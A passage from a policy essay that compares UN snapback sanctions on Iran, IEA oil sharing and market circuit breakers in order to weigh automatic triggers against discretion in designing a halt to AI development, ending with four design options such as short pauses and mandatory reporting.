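But it did not make governments act quickly. Iran began to reduce its compliance in 2019, and the three European governments acted seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They may have been more willing to use a power they were about to lose.

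The snapback also left room for disputes about who could start it. The United States tried to start it in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. Davenport (2020) reports in *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran* that the remaining parties replied that the United States was no longer a participant, while Washington pointed out that the resolution still named it as one. Russia also disputed the European notice in 2025.

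Restoring the sanctions then proved easier than monitoring them. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council had to appoint a panel of experts by consensus and failed to do so for a year. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports Russia's argument that resolution 2231 had expired the previous October. For an AI halt, members should therefore appoint the inspectors before any crisis and let them keep working until a majority votes to stop them.

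Using a trigger can also reduce the information available later. Iran warned in 2015 that it might stop meeting its commitments if the sanctions returned. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes Iran's plan to suspend an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects its nuclear sites. Similarly, AI companies that now give evaluators voluntary access might withdraw it if a bad result could stop their work. A binding trigger therefore needs a legal right of inspection.

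| | Oil sharing | Circuit breakers | Snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Supply loss of 7 percent | Share index falls 7 percent in a day | A participant believes there is a serious breach |
| Who starts it | IEA Secretariat | Software | Any participating state |
| Time until it takes effect | Up to 23 days | Seconds | 30 days |
| Duration | Until the shortage ends | 15 minutes | Until the Council lifts the sanctions |
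| Who bears most of the cost | Members with more than their share of oil | Traders, briefly | Iran |
| Used | Never | 1997 and March 2020 | September 2025 |

### The case for discretion

IEA members often had good reasons not to act, as in Sweden's case in 1979 and after the hurricanes of 2008. People who examine each situation can notice when a number is misleading. This argument for discretion is in some ways stronger for AI, because its dangers are harder to measure than a loss of oil. A rule based on today's tests might soon halt harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

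Discretion also lets a company or government take its competitors into account, which was Anthropic's reason for giving up its unconditional promise to pause. A developer that keeps the decision open can offer to stop if its competitors do.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 show that discretion does not always mean inaction. A formal threshold could make such voluntary steps rarer, because companies might come to treat everything below it as permitted.

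A long needless halt would also do harm. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients would die waiting for treatments, so C includes much more than lost profits. Assuming that L is large enough to make any rule worthwhile would justify a halt on almost any suspicion. A government that halted AI development for months over a false alarm might also lose the public support it needed for another halt.

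Discretion is the better choice for a long halt if the danger develops slowly enough for people to see it and correct their mistakes. It is riskier when a mistake is permanent. IEA members who waited too long over Libya could still release oil later, but a developer cannot recall a model once thieves have copied it. Discretion also works only if the people who hold it are willing to stop, and the companies' leaders are under commercial pressure to continue.

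### Four design options

A rule could start a short pause and leave people to decide on a longer one. Circuit breakers have graduated steps like this, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts already applies the idea to individual tests and training runs. Short pauses are attractive in the model. If a pause costs a twentieth as much as a full halt and gives investigators enough time to recognise a real danger, the example rule is worth using once L exceeds about 0.17 times the cost of a full halt. Doubling the false-alarm rate would raise that figure to only 0.4. But the pause prevents the loss only if a longer halt follows when the danger is real, so each step should lead to the next unless an outside body finds it safe to resume.

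Reporting duties could start even earlier, at a lower threshold. IEA members did use their emergency questionnaires, which did not oblige anyone to give up oil. AI developers could be required to report their computing power, test results and security incidents more often once a model approached a danger threshold. The body receiving the reports should publish its conclusion and reasons by a fixed date, even if it decided that the condition was not met. The IEA published no such conclusion in 2026. Publication would not force anyone to act, and some details would have to stay secret, but the public would know if the body had decided to do nothing.

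Governments could also agree in advance on a package of measures that a named official could start, as IEA members did before the Gulf War in 1991. The package would specify which training runs stop, who checks the data centres and which work continues, such as security repairs and safety research. The official might be able to pause training for 30 days, after which resuming it would require a vote. The 1991 plan is only moderately good evidence for this option, because it covered a single war that members expected within days. An official with no commercial stake would be less tempted to wait than a company's chief executive, but could still hesitate for fear of a costly false alarm. Letting any two or three member governments start the pause too would reduce dependence on one person, and limiting repeated use would discourage governments from using it to hold back a rival.

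Any of these designs could fail if developers could prevent a halt just by promising milder measures. The IEA's 1995 policy created a similar risk for oil sharing, but nobody outside the agency knows whether it affected the outcome in 2026. The argument for limiting the use of milder measures in place of a halt is therefore based on the policy's wording, not on a proven failure. An evaluator could report the danger both with and without the proposed safeguards, and count only safeguards that had passed an outside test. Developers would also need a deadline for making the safeguards work, and the halt would begin if they missed it. Refusing to count safeguards at all would be a mistake, because companies would then gain nothing from building them early.
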